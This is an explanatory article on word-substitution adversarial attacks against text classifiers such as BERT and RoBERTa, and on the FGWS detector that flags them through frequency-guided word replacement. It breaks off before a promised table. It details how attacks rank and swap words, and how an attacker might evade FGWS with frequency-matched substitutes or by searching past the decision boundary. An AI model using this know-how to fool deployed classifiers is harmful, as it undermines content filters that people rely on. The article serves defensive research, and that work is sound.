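# Detecting adversarial word substitutions from changes in a classifier's score

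## Attacks on text classifiers and the task of detecting them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters and software that sorts news stories by topic are examples. Much of the research on attacks uses sentiment classification, where the texts are reviews of films or restaurants and the classes are "positive" and "negative".

The classifier computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) uses f(X) for the list of probabilities that a classifier gives for a text X, and f(X)_y for the probability of one class y, which is the prediction score of that class. The scores add up to one, so a review with a positive score of 0.98 has a negative score of 0.02.

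An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, while a human reader still takes it to mean the same thing. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. In one example from Mozes and colleagues, a victim classifier built on the language model RoBERTa rates the line "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with a score of 99.9%. The attack replaces "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", and the classifier then rates the line negative with a score of 56.3%.

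The phrase "odoriferous romantic comedy" sounds unnatural, and it is debatable whether the line still means the same. Formal definitions of adversarial examples try to exclude such cases. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) require that the classifier label the original correctly and the altered text differently, and that the pair satisfy constraints the attacker chooses. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sort those constraints into four kinds: the change should preserve the meaning, preserve the grammar, leave most of the characters in place, and not make a reader suspicious. Some attacks don't try to meet all four, and an attack can fail to meet a constraint even when it tries.

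### How a word-substitution attack proceeds

A word-substitution attack replaces whole words in a text with other real words that are similar in meaning or fit the same context. In the attacks relevant here, the attacker has no access to the classifier's internals and only submits texts and reads the scores it returns. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a good example of such an attack.

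The attacker first finds out which words the prediction hangs on. TextFooler deletes one word at a time and records how far the score of the correct class y falls:

importance of word w = f(X)_y − f(X without w)_y

If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's score to that word's importance. It then sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the".

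TextFooler then works down the list. For the top word, it collects up to 50 candidates of similar meaning and discards those with a different part of speech. It also uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into comparable lists of numbers, to discard candidates that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. It tries each remaining candidate in the text. If any of them flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that stays closest to the original sentence, and the attack ends. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the correct label and goes on to the next word.

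Much of TextFooler's effect comes from its ranking step. On short film reviews, the full attack cut the accuracy of a classifier built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead changed the same number of words chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. However, the attack requires many queries to the classifier, about 166 per short review and 1,134 per long one.

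The search ends as soon as the predicted class flips, so it doesn't try to raise the wrong class's score any further. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RTD-Guard* that adversarial examples often sit just past the boundary between classes, where a small intervention can undo them. The 56.3% above is consistent with that conclusion, but an example in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) is not. Changing "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" flips the classifier's prediction for a damning review to positive, and the raw outputs listed in the paper work out to a score of about 98% for the wrong class.

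### Where the replacements come from

The source of the replacement words matters for detection because FGWS, Mozes and colleagues' detector, looks for words that are rare in the victim classifier's training data.

The PWWS attack (probability weighted word saliency, 2019) takes its replacements from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. For each word in the text, it picks the synonym that lowers the correct class's score most. It then ranks the words by both that drop and their saliency, a measure of how much the prediction depends on each word. WordNet has a separate synonym set for each sense of a word, but the attack does not check which sense the sentence uses, which is presumably why "sweet" was replaced with "odoriferous" in a description of a comedy.

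TextFooler and the genetic attack (2018) use word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in large amounts of text, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. Plain embeddings are a problem for an attacker because "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and end up close together. Both attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to move synonyms together and opposites apart, and they choose substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours.

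TextFooler searches the text word by word, while the genetic attack keeps a set of altered copies, makes further random swaps in them and carries forward the copies that come closest to flipping the label. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but it allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues held both attacks to the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often. TextFooler's settings also vary between papers. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, while Yoo and colleagues list 0.5 for the version in TextAttack, the software library they used to generate their benchmark. The version used to test detectors may therefore pick odder words than TextFooler's original description suggests.

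*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gets its candidate words from BERT, a masked language model, which is trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it. BAE hides a word in the text, has BERT predict 50 candidates, and tries those in its place. It can also insert new words next to existing ones. The candidates fit the context but may change the meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". BAE therefore filters the candidates by part of speech and sentence similarity, much as TextFooler does.

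These filters may not work well. Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original reviews with successful attacks and asked annotators to label the sentiment of each. Across three datasets, the annotators labelled 90 to 96% of the originals correctly, but only 79 to 83% of TextFooler's texts and 84 to 85% of those in which BAE had only replaced words. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. So some of the "adversarial examples" in detection benchmarks are texts whose meaning changed, and detectors still get credit for flagging them.

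Morris and colleagues built TF-adj in response to that finding. It runs TextFooler's search with much stricter similarity limits and a grammar checker. One of its successful attacks only changes "film" to "films". But TF-adj seldom succeeds. Against BERT on long film reviews, Yoo and colleagues measured success rates of 99% for TextFooler, 97% for PWWS, 64% for BAE and 11% for TF-adj.

All five attacks date from 2018 to 2020, which is old for this field, but four of them are still the standard test in 2026. Zhu and colleagues evaluate their new detector on PWWS, TextFooler, BAE and TF-adj, using the benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released in 2022. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, also treats TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines, and *WADBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting web attacks, includes both in its robustness tests. The 2022 benchmark omits the genetic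 attack, but work on evolutionary attacks continues. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a new one that draws on each word's ten nearest neighbours in an embedding. The standard tests are not necessarily hard, since TextFooler was the weakest of the attacks in *WADBERT* and Zhu and colleagues still defend a BERT classifier.

Character-level edits alter the letters inside a word. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) lists deletions, insertions, swaps, look-alike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and simulated typing errors. Mosca and colleagues note that a character-level edit produces a text that looks like the original, while a word substitution produces one that means the same. The classifier usually does not recognise the misspelled word, but a reader corrects it easily. Spell checkers catch many such edits,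 which is one reason research on detection has concentrated on whole words. A detector that looks up synonyms has trouble with these edits because a misspelled word has none.

### Detection, robust training and what a detector may use

The owner of a classifier can respond to attacks in two ways. One is robust training, which changes the classifier so that attacks fail more often, typically by adding adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. When Jin and colleagues tried this on short film reviews, accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. Robust training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary text, as Morris and colleagues found when they trained on TextFooler's examples, though not when they trained on TF-adj's.

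Detection adds a separate check that flags suspicious texts, without changing the classifier or having to recover the right label. Yoo and colleagues point out that flagging a text is sometimes preferable to correcting its label, for example when a firm counts positive and negative reviews to learn what its customers think. The firm gains nothing from correctly labeling an attacker's text and would do better to discard it.

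Detectors vary in what they need, and comparisons between them make little sense without knowing it.

- Some use only the victim's prediction scores, which anyone who can submit texts can read. Even then the number of queries matters. The detector of Mosca and colleagues queries the victim once for every word in the text, and that of Zhu and colleagues twice in all.
- Some need the classifier's internals, such as the outputs of its hidden layers or its gradients (how strongly the result would respond to tiny changes in each input). A company that runs its own classifier has these anyway. The requirement bites when the classifier is somebody else's online service.
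- Some need sample attacks to learn from, and may then do badly on an attack they have never met.

The categories are not clearly separated. Zhu and colleagues classify FGWS as needing no attack data, whereas Yoo and colleagues mark it as needing some. Both classifications are reasonable, because FGWS does not learn from attacks, but Mozes and colleagues used sample attacks to tune one of its settings.

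### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 adversarial examples and 100 unaltered texts, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80 | 20 |
| Unaltered | 10 | 90 |

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered texts that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, here 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate, here 2 × 0.889 × 0.8 / (0.889 + 0.8) = 84.2%.

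These figures all depend on the detector's threshold. Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag the text if the score exceeds the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. TPR10 is the true positive rate when the threshold is set to flag exactly 10% of unaltered texts. In the table, it is 80%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one adversarial and one unaltered text, 10,000 pairs here, in which the adversarial text has the higher detection score, with ties counting as half. If the adversarial text scores higher in 9,000 pairs and ties in 200, the AUC is 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

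When a test set has equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered texts and the false positive rate is fixed at 10%, F1 can be calculated from TPR10. The two scores are therefore not separate evidence, though papers often report them side by side as if they were. F1 also depends on the proportion of adversarial texts. In one test by Yoo and colleagues, with about nine unaltered texts for every adversarial one, their detector's F1 dropped from 95.0% to 73.7% while its true positive rate stayed at 98.8%.

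The benchmarks also normally include only successful attacks, but real attackers sometimes fail, and a detector in use receives their failed attempts too. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts to the adversarial texts, detection of BAE and TF-adj got much worse. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because a failed attempt can be nearly identical to the original text.

### The datasets

Five collections of English text recur in this research. The medians below come from Yoo and colleagues and the means from Jin and colleagues.

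| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Typical length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews | positive, negative | 161 (median), 215 (mean) |
| Yelp | restaurant reviews | positive, negative | 152 (given as both) |
| AG News | news headlines with short descriptions | world, sports, business, science and technology | 44 (median), 43 (mean) |
| Rotten Tomatoes | single sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 20 (mean) |
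| SST-2 | short film review texts | positive, negative | 16 (median) |

Text length affects both attacks and detectors. TextFooler had to change about 17% of the words in a Rotten Tomatoes sentence to flip BERT's label, but only 6% of those in an IMDb review. Yoo and colleagues found that every detector they compared did worse on SST-2 than on the longer texts of IMDb and AG News, and they suspect that length is the reason. They left TF-adj out of their SST-2 results because it succeeded on only about 80 of some 1,700 texts, too few to test detectors on.

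## How FGWS chooses suspect words by their frequency

A detector doesn't have the original text, so it needs a way to pick out words that an attacker may have substituted. FGWS treats a word as suspect if it seldom occurs in the victim classifier's training data. Mozes and colleagues chose this criterion because they found that existing attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones.

### The gap between replaced words and their substitutes

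Mozes and colleagues ran four attacks: PWWS, the genetic attack, and two simple baselines called RANDOM and PRIORITIZED. RANDOM picks words at random and replaces each with a random WordNet synonym, without consulting the classifier. PRIORITIZED also picks words at random, but chooses the synonym that most changes the score of the correct class. They attacked RoBERTa and two older kinds of neural network, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent one (LSTM), using 2,000 IMDb reviews and the 1,821 test texts of SST-2.

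None of these attacks is designed to pick rare words. Mozes and colleagues left out attacks that misspell words on purpose, because misspelled words are usually missing from the training data and would produce the frequency gap automatically.

They then compared the log frequencies of the replaced words with those of the substitutes. Mozes and colleagues give the formula in their 2020 preprint:

φ(x) = ln(1 + number of times x occurs in the training data)

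The formula adds 1 to each word's count because ln 0 is undefined. An out-of-vocabulary word, which has a count of 0, therefore has φ = ln 1 = 0, and a word that occurs once has φ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The version published in 2021 omits the formula, but its averages include unseen words, so φ is presumably still 0 for them.

These are the published averages for the attacks on RoBERTa. The last two columns leave out substitutes that never occur in the training data.

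| Dataset | Attack | Replaced words, mean φ | Substitutes, mean φ | d | Seen substitutes, mean φ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RANDOM | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | RANDOM | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
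| SST-2 | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

On IMDb, PWWS typically swapped a word that occurs about 990 times in the training reviews (a φ of 6.9) for one that occurs about 80 times (a φ of 4.4). In one SST-2 text from the preprint, PWWS changed "clever" to "ingenious", which lowered φ from 5.55 (about 256 occurrences) to 3.56 (about 34).

Mozes and colleagues tested the difference in two ways. The first is the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the two groups differ in mean frequency with how probable they are if the groups don't. A value above 100 conventionally counts as extreme evidence, and here it exceeded 10^55 in every comparison. This leaves little doubt that the difference is real. But a Bayes factor grows with the number of observations, and there were many swaps, so a value this large doesn't show that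 the difference is big enough to catch an attacker.

Cohen's d, the number in the table, is more useful for that. It is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread of φ within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one. For the CNN and the LSTM, d was between 1.0 and 2.0 when unseen words were included.

### Where the gap comes from

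The paper shows that the gap exists. Why it exists is a matter of inference.

The substitutes are probably rarer than the original words partly because of how dictionaries list synonyms. A word taken from a review is likely to be common, because common words make up most of any text, but WordNet includes synonyms however rarely they are used. Most synonyms of a common word will therefore be rarer than the word itself. The results for RANDOM support this explanation. RANDOM doesn't use the classifier, yet it has the largest d of the four attacks on both datasets. This is partly because it replaced more common words, but in the preprint, where RANDOM and PWWS replaced words of similar frequency, the drops in frequency were still nearly the same. For BERT on IMDb, φ fell by an average of 2.5 under RANDOM and 2.3 under PWWS.

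The other candidate explanation is that classifiers have seen rare words less often and therefore handle them worse. An attack that keeps whatever lowers the score would then drift towards rare words without looking for them. The two baselines allow a rough check, because they differ mainly in that PRIORITIZED keeps the most damaging synonym. If rare words did more damage, its substitutes should be rarer than those of RANDOM. These are the mean φ values, again without unseen words:

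| Victim | IMDb, RANDOM | IMDb, PRIORITIZED | SST-2, RANDOM | SST-2, PRIORITIZED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| CNN | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The results for the LSTM and the CNN fit the explanation, but those for RoBERTa show no sign of it. A plausible reason is that RoBERTa had already learned from a large amount of general text before its training on reviews, while φ is based only on the reviews, so a word with φ = 0 can still be familiar to RoBERTa. This comparison is limited evidence, because averages are crude and Mozes and colleagues don't make the comparison themselves.

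An experiment by Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, supports the same conclusion for the CNN. They randomly substituted words in IMDb test reviews to produce two versions of each review, one with a lower average word frequency and one with a higher average. The CNN gave the correct class a lower score on the versions with rarer words, but did about as well on the versions with more common words as on the originals. However, a rare synonym is often also a bad one. In one of PWWS's IMDb examples, "undecomposed" replaces "good", and it's hard to know whether the word's rarity or its poor fit lowers the score.

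Inserting rare words fools a classifier much less often than inserting rare words and testing each swap against the classifier. In the preprint, Mozes and colleagues built an attack that picks words at random and replaces each with the rarest available candidate, changing up to 20% of the text. On IMDb it fooled BERT in 17% of cases and the LSTM in 27%. When the attack tested each swap and kept only those that lowered the correct class's score, the success rates rose to 55% and 85%.

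### How far the two groups overlap

FGWS has to pick out individual words, so a difference in averages may not be enough. If φ is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the probability that a randomly chosen substitute is rarer than a randomly chosen replaced word is N(d/√2), where N is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 76% for PWWS on IMDb (d = 1.0) and 82% for the genetic attack (d = 1.3), compared with 50% for guessing.

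The normal distribution fits poorly when unseen words are included, because they all have φ = 0. In the table of averages, PWWS's substitutes on SST-2 have a mean of 2.9 with unseen words and 4.0 without them. If unseen words count as zero, this implies that about 28% of the substitutes never occur in the training data. The same calculation gives about 47% for the genetic attack on SST-2. On IMDb the figures are only about 12% and 8%, probably because its training set has a much larger vocabulary (64,824 different words, compared with 13,845 for SST-2, according to the preprint).

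Without the unseen words, d on SST-2 drops to 0.4 for both PWWS and the genetic attack, so the substitute is the rarer word in only about 61% of random pairs. That is a weak signal for a detector. On IMDb, d hardly changes, so the frequency gap there doesn't depend on the unseen words.

Individual swaps can also replace a word with a more frequent one. In one IMDb review, PWWS changed "check" to "stop", which raised φ from 6.19 (about 490 occurrences) to 6.54 (about 690).

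Lu and colleagues report a figure that sounds much better, but it describes whole texts rather than individual substitutions. They ran six attacks on three classifiers, using IMDb and AG News, and found that 91% of the adversarial examples had a lower average word frequency than the original, while 8% had a higher one. When an attack changes several words, the other swaps can outweigh a few that introduce more common words. The average also uses plain counts instead of logarithms, so one swap of a very common word can decide the result for the whole text.

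In their data, the average frequency of pairs of neighbouring words fell in 93.5% of the adversarial examples and rose in only 3.9%. FGWS doesn't use this information because it counts single words. In one film review, an attack changed "impressed" to "stunning", which occurs more often in the training data (22 times against 6), so FGWS treats "stunning" as the less suspicious of the two. But the pairs that "impressed" formed with the words on either side occurred once and four times, while the pairs that "stunning" forms with the same words never occur.

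The size of the gap depends on who or what chooses the substitutes. In the experiment reported in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 crowdworkers changed single words in 170 IMDb reviews to try to mislead RoBERTa. They succeeded in 49% of the reviews, but independent raters found that only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the crowdworkers' swaps with those of four automated attacks on the same reviews. SememePSO, the only one not yet mentioned, finds substitutes through a database that breaks words into small units of meaning.

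| Attacker | Mean fall in φ per swap | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Genetic | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

Because these differences come from actual pairs, they allow a more direct estimate than random pairs do. If the differences are normally distributed, the substitute is the rarer word in about 83% of TextFooler's swaps, 69% of BAE's and 58% of the crowdworkers'. BAE's large standard deviation makes sense because BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, and those may be very common.

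The genetic attack's d is 0.5 in the follow-up, compared with 1.3 in the FGWS paper. The follow-up used a faster variant of the attack and kept only texts that human raters judged to have kept their sentiment. Either difference could explain the drop. If the filtering does, part of the gap in the FGWS paper came from substitutes that changed the meaning.

An attacker who knew about FGWS could allow only substitutes as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this restriction in preliminary experiments and found that it made the attacks substantially less effective, because it left fewer candidate substitutes. They give no figures, and they leave open whether FGWS would work against attacks with a smaller frequency gap.

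### The eligible set and the frequency threshold

The selection rule itself is one line. For a text X, the set of suspect words is

X_E = {x ∈ X : φ(x) < δ}

where δ is the frequency threshold. Every word below it is eligible for replacement by a commoner word of similar meaning, and FGWS then reads the score change.

Selecting suspect words requires only a table of word counts and no queries to the classifier. The selection doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence or on the word's influence on the prediction, so a word is suspect either in every text or in none. In one example from the preprint, the genetic attack changed "hilarious" to "droll" in "Thurman and lewis are hilarious throughout". FGWS replaced "droll" (φ = 3.22), but also "Thurman" (1.95) and "lewis" (2.94), which are actors' names that the attack had not changed. "Droll" occurs about 24 times in the training data, so a rule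 that flagged only unseen words would have missed it.

The right value of δ depends on the training data, since a word has a higher φ in a larger collection. On IMDb, the words that PWWS replaced had a mean φ of 6.9, against 4.8 on SST-2. Mozes and colleagues therefore chose δ separately for each combination of classifier and dataset:

1. They attacked the validation texts, which are texts held back from training, with PRIORITIZED. There were 1,000 such texts for IMDb and 872 for SST-2.
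2. They took the φ values of the replaceable words in the training set and read off the percentiles 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. This gave eleven candidate values for δ.
3. They ran FGWS with each candidate and compared how well it detected the attacked texts.

At the 0th percentile, δ equals the φ of the rarest replaceable word in the training set, so essentially only unseen words fall below it. At the 100th percentile, nearly every replaceable word is suspect. In the preprint, the AUC generally improved as δ rose, but fell noticeably at the 100th percentile. Raising δ also means rewriting more of an unaltered text. On SST-2, the classifiers' accuracy on these rewritten texts tended to fall as δ rose. On IMDb, it was unaffected up to the 40th percentile, then fluctuated, and fell sharply at the 100th.

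FGWS uses attack data for this tuning, although Zhu and colleagues class it as needing none. Mozes and colleagues say they assume the defender has access to both baseline attacks. They tuned δ on RANDOM in the preprint and switched to PRIORITIZED in the published version because that attack succeeds more often and so supplies more examples.

The dependence is mild, since choosing one number from eleven options leaves little room to fit the threshold to a particular attack. Still, PRIORITIZED is similar to PWWS, because both use WordNet and pick the synonym with the greatest effect on the score. PWWS is therefore a somewhat easier test for FGWS than an attack with a different source of words would be.

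### Two attacks that FGWS missed

Mozes and colleagues show two false negatives, which are adversarial examples that FGWS missed. In the first, the genetic attack changed "just the same old killings" to "just the same ancient killings" in a lukewarm IMDb review of the horror film *Graduation Day*. RoBERTa's prediction changed from negative (71.3%) to positive (53.5%).

The substitution fits the frequency pattern, since it replaced "old", which occurs about 3,070 times (φ = 8.03), with "ancient", which occurs about 157 times (φ = 5.06). This drop of 3.0 in φ is slightly larger than the genetic attack's average on IMDb. But FGWS receives only the altered text, so it checks the frequency of "ancient" alone, and 157 occurrences presumably put that word above δ. FGWS replaced nothing in the review, so the score change was exactly zero.

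If that is the reason, δ for RoBERTa on IMDb was at most 5.06, and we can roughly estimate how many substitutes are too frequent for FGWS to treat as suspect. The genetic attack's substitutes on IMDb have a mean φ of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 2.3, so if φ is normally distributed, about 28% of them lie above 5.06. For PWWS, with a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.5, about 40% do. A lower δ would increase both shares.

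But FGWS doesn't have to find every substitute to restore the correct label. In the IMDb review where PWWS changed "check" to "stop", it also changed "wonderful" to "tremendous" and "good" to "undecomposed", among others. FGWS left "stop" and "tremendous" alone but changed "undecomposed" back to "good", and RoBERTa returned to the correct label with 88.9% confidence. The *Graduation Day* review contained only one swap, so when FGWS missed it, there was no other substitute to reverse.

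The other false negative is the SST-2 text "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist". PWWS changed "magic" to "deception", "hard" to "laborious" and "resist" to "hold", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive (100.0%) to negative (84.4%). FGWS left all three substitutes in place. It replaced only an original word, changing "unmistakable" (φ = 2.48) to "subtle" (φ = 4.52).

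This raised the negative score from 84.4% to 97.8%, a score change of 0.844 − 0.978 = −0.134. FGWS flags a text only when the change is positive and large enough, so it did not flag this one. The example doesn't show whether FGWS left the three substitutes in place because they were too common to be suspect or because it found no more common words to replace them with. Replacing one of them would have been enough, since DISP, a detector that Mozes and colleagues used for comparison, replaced only "laborious", oddly with "able", and RoBERTa went back to positive with 99.9%.

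## How FGWS replaces words and reads the score change

After identifying suspect words, FGWS replaces each one with a more common word of similar meaning and submits the rewritten text to the victim classifier. If the score of the predicted class falls far enough, FGWS flags the text. Mozes and colleagues call the input text X and the rewritten text X'.

### The candidate set

For each suspect word x, FGWS builds a candidate set S(x) from the synonyms of x in WordNet and the K words closest to x in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. Mozes and colleagues set K to the average number of WordNet synonyms per word in the validation texts, which was 6 for IMDb and 8 for SST-2. Some words have no candidates, and FGWS leaves those unchanged.

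FGWS picks the candidate with the highest log frequency φ and uses it only if it is more frequent than the original word x. In one IMDb review, for example, it changed "stoop" (φ = 2.40, about 10 occurrences in the training data) to "sit" (φ = 6.22, about 500).

FGWS chooses among candidates by frequency alone. It doesn't prefer those closer in meaning, and it doesn't check the part of speech or the rest of the sentence, as TextFooler and BAE do. An attacker needs such checks because a human has to accept the altered text, but nobody has to read X'. The results can be odd, as when FGWS changed "identifying traits" to "place traits" in the same review. Mozes and colleagues don't mention adjusting the GloVe embeddings to separate antonyms, so a candidate set may well include words that mean the opposite of x.

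If an attack took its substitute from WordNet, the candidate set will normally include the original word, because synonym sets work in both directions. For example, if an attack used WordNet to replace "sweet" with "odoriferous", FGWS can find "sweet" by looking up "odoriferous". Names are an exception. PWWS can also replace a name with the most frequent name of the same type from texts of other classes (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*). That name is not a synonym of the original, and it may be too common for FGWS to treat as suspect.

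Nearest neighbours in an embedding don't have to be mutual, so FGWS's candidates for replacing a word inserted by the genetic attack may not include the original word. FGWS often doesn't need it. RoBERTa classified the SST-2 text "first good then bothersome" as negative with a score of 74.5%. The genetic attack changed "bothersome" to "galling", and RoBERTa classified the result as positive with a score of 88.7%. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying" rather than "bothersome", and RoBERTa again predicted negative, with a score of 91.3%, higher than for the original text.

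### The decision rule

The complete procedure is short:

```
input: text X, classifier f, log frequencies φ,
       frequency threshold δ, decision threshold γ

y  = class with the highest score in f(X)        # first query
X' = copy of X
for each word x in X with φ(x) < δ:
    S = WordNet synonyms of x + K nearest GloVe neighbours of x
    if S is not empty:
        w = the word in S with the highest φ
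        if φ(w) > φ(x): replace x with w in X'

score change = f(X)_y − f(X')_y                  # second query
flag X if score change > γ
```

The class y is the classifier's prediction for X, whether or not it is correct, because the detector doesn't have access to the correct class. If an attack has succeeded, y is the wrong class, and a good repair lowers the score for y.

FGWS flags a text when its score change exceeds the decision threshold γ, so γ controls the false positive rate. Mozes and colleagues in effect set γ just high enough that FGWS flags at most 10% of the unaltered validation texts, which is at most 100 of the 1,000 for IMDb and 87 of the 872 for SST-2.

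The two thresholds depend on each other. With a higher δ, FGWS replaces more words in unaltered texts, which changes their scores more, so γ must rise to keep the false positive rate at 10%. The code released by Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2021) therefore takes the maximum false positive rate as an input when tuning δ. The 10% limit is guaranteed only for the validation texts. On the test texts for RoBERTa, the rate was 9.3% for IMDb and 11.4% for SST-2.

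### A worked example

The comedy review from the first section illustrates the procedure. PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy".

1. FGWS submits the attacked text. RoBERTa predicts negative with 56.3%, so y is "negative" and f(X)_y = 0.563.
2. "Impertinent" and "odoriferous" are both rare enough to be suspect words.
3. The most frequent candidate for "impertinent" is "smart", and the most frequent candidate for "odoriferous" is "sweet". Both are more common than the words they replace, so FGWS makes both replacements. X' is now identical to the original review.
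4. FGWS submits X'. RoBERTa predicts positive with 99.9%, which leaves 0.1% for negative, so f(X')_y = 0.001.
5. The score change is 0.563 − 0.001 = 0.562. FGWS flags the text if this exceeds γ.

RoBERTa gave a positive score of 100.0% to an unaltered SST-2 review that calls its subject "a hoot and a half". FGWS changed "candidate" to "nomination", "stump" to "stamp" and "speech" to "words". The score still stayed at 100.0%, presumably because FGWS left the praise elsewhere in the sentence untouched.

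The table adds the "galling" example and the IMDb review in which PWWS changed "good" to "undecomposed".

| Text | Predicted class y | f(X)_y | f(X')_y | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, "impertinent odoriferous" | negative | 0.563 | 0.001 | 0.562 |
| Attacked, "first good then galling" | positive | 0.887 | 0.087 | 0.800 |
| Attacked, "undecomposed fun" | negative | 0.601 | 0.111 | 0.490 |
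| Unaltered, "a hoot and a half" | positive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

### Why partial repair can be enough

In the "undecomposed" review, FGWS left two of the attacker's words in place, and the score still fell by 0.490. Replacing only some of the attacker's words often works because attacks stop once the predicted class flips, which can leave the text just past the boundary between classes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the genetic attack, includes an example where the search stopped when an LSTM rated a damning film review positive with only 59.8% confidence.

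*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes such attacks as a chain of small changes, each of which lowers the score of the correct class. The classifier still predicted the correct class before the last swap, so undoing only that swap must restore the label.

Undoing an earlier swap may also work. Suppose three swaps lower the score of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.62 and finally to 0.44. The score must rise by just over 0.06 to return to the correct side of 0.5. If the effects of the swaps added up, undoing the first would raise the score by 0.15 and undoing the second would raise it by 0.18, so either would be enough. But words interact, so this isn't guaranteed.

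Some swaps move a text well past the decision boundary. In one example from Ren and colleagues, changing "funny" to "laughable" moved an LSTM's prediction from 96.7% positive to 74.8% negative. When an attack that makes one swap at a time overshoots like this, the last swap causes all of the overshoot. FGWS then has to undo that swap or find another change that offsets it.

The way classifiers compute their scores also helps. With two classes, the score of class y is

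f(X)_y = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the classifier's raw output for class y minus its raw output for the other class. The same change in z has a large effect on a score near 0.5 and almost none on a score near 1. At 0.563, the attacked comedy review has z ≈ 0.25, and lowering z by 2 would cut the score to 0.148, a drop of about 0.41. At 0.999, a text has z ≈ 6.9, and lowering z by 2 would cut the score only to 0.993, a drop of 0.006. Clumsy replacements in a confidently classified text therefore do little harm, while an attacked text near the boundary responds to a modest repair. An unaltered text also moves easily if the classifier was already unsure about it, which is one way false alarms arise.

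The same principle applies outside text. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) correct attacked images and audio by attacking them again until the label changes. They say adversarial examples far from the decision boundary are a harder case.

### Attacks that don't stop at the boundary

If attacked texts could be detected only because they lie near the decision boundary, FGWS would be a complicated way to find uncertain predictions, and an attacker could defeat it by continuing the search a little longer. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *ADDMU* by making the attacks continue until the wrong class reached a set score, 0.9 for SST-2 and AG News. This hardly affected the quality of the texts. On SST-2, people's average rating of how well the meaning survived fell from 3.96 to 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5.

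Yin and colleagues then ran several detectors on both kinds of attack. One was a baseline that flags any text whose highest prediction score is low. The figures below are true positive rates in percent for attacks on BERT, with a permitted false positive rate of 10%. "Extended" means the attack continued past the boundary.

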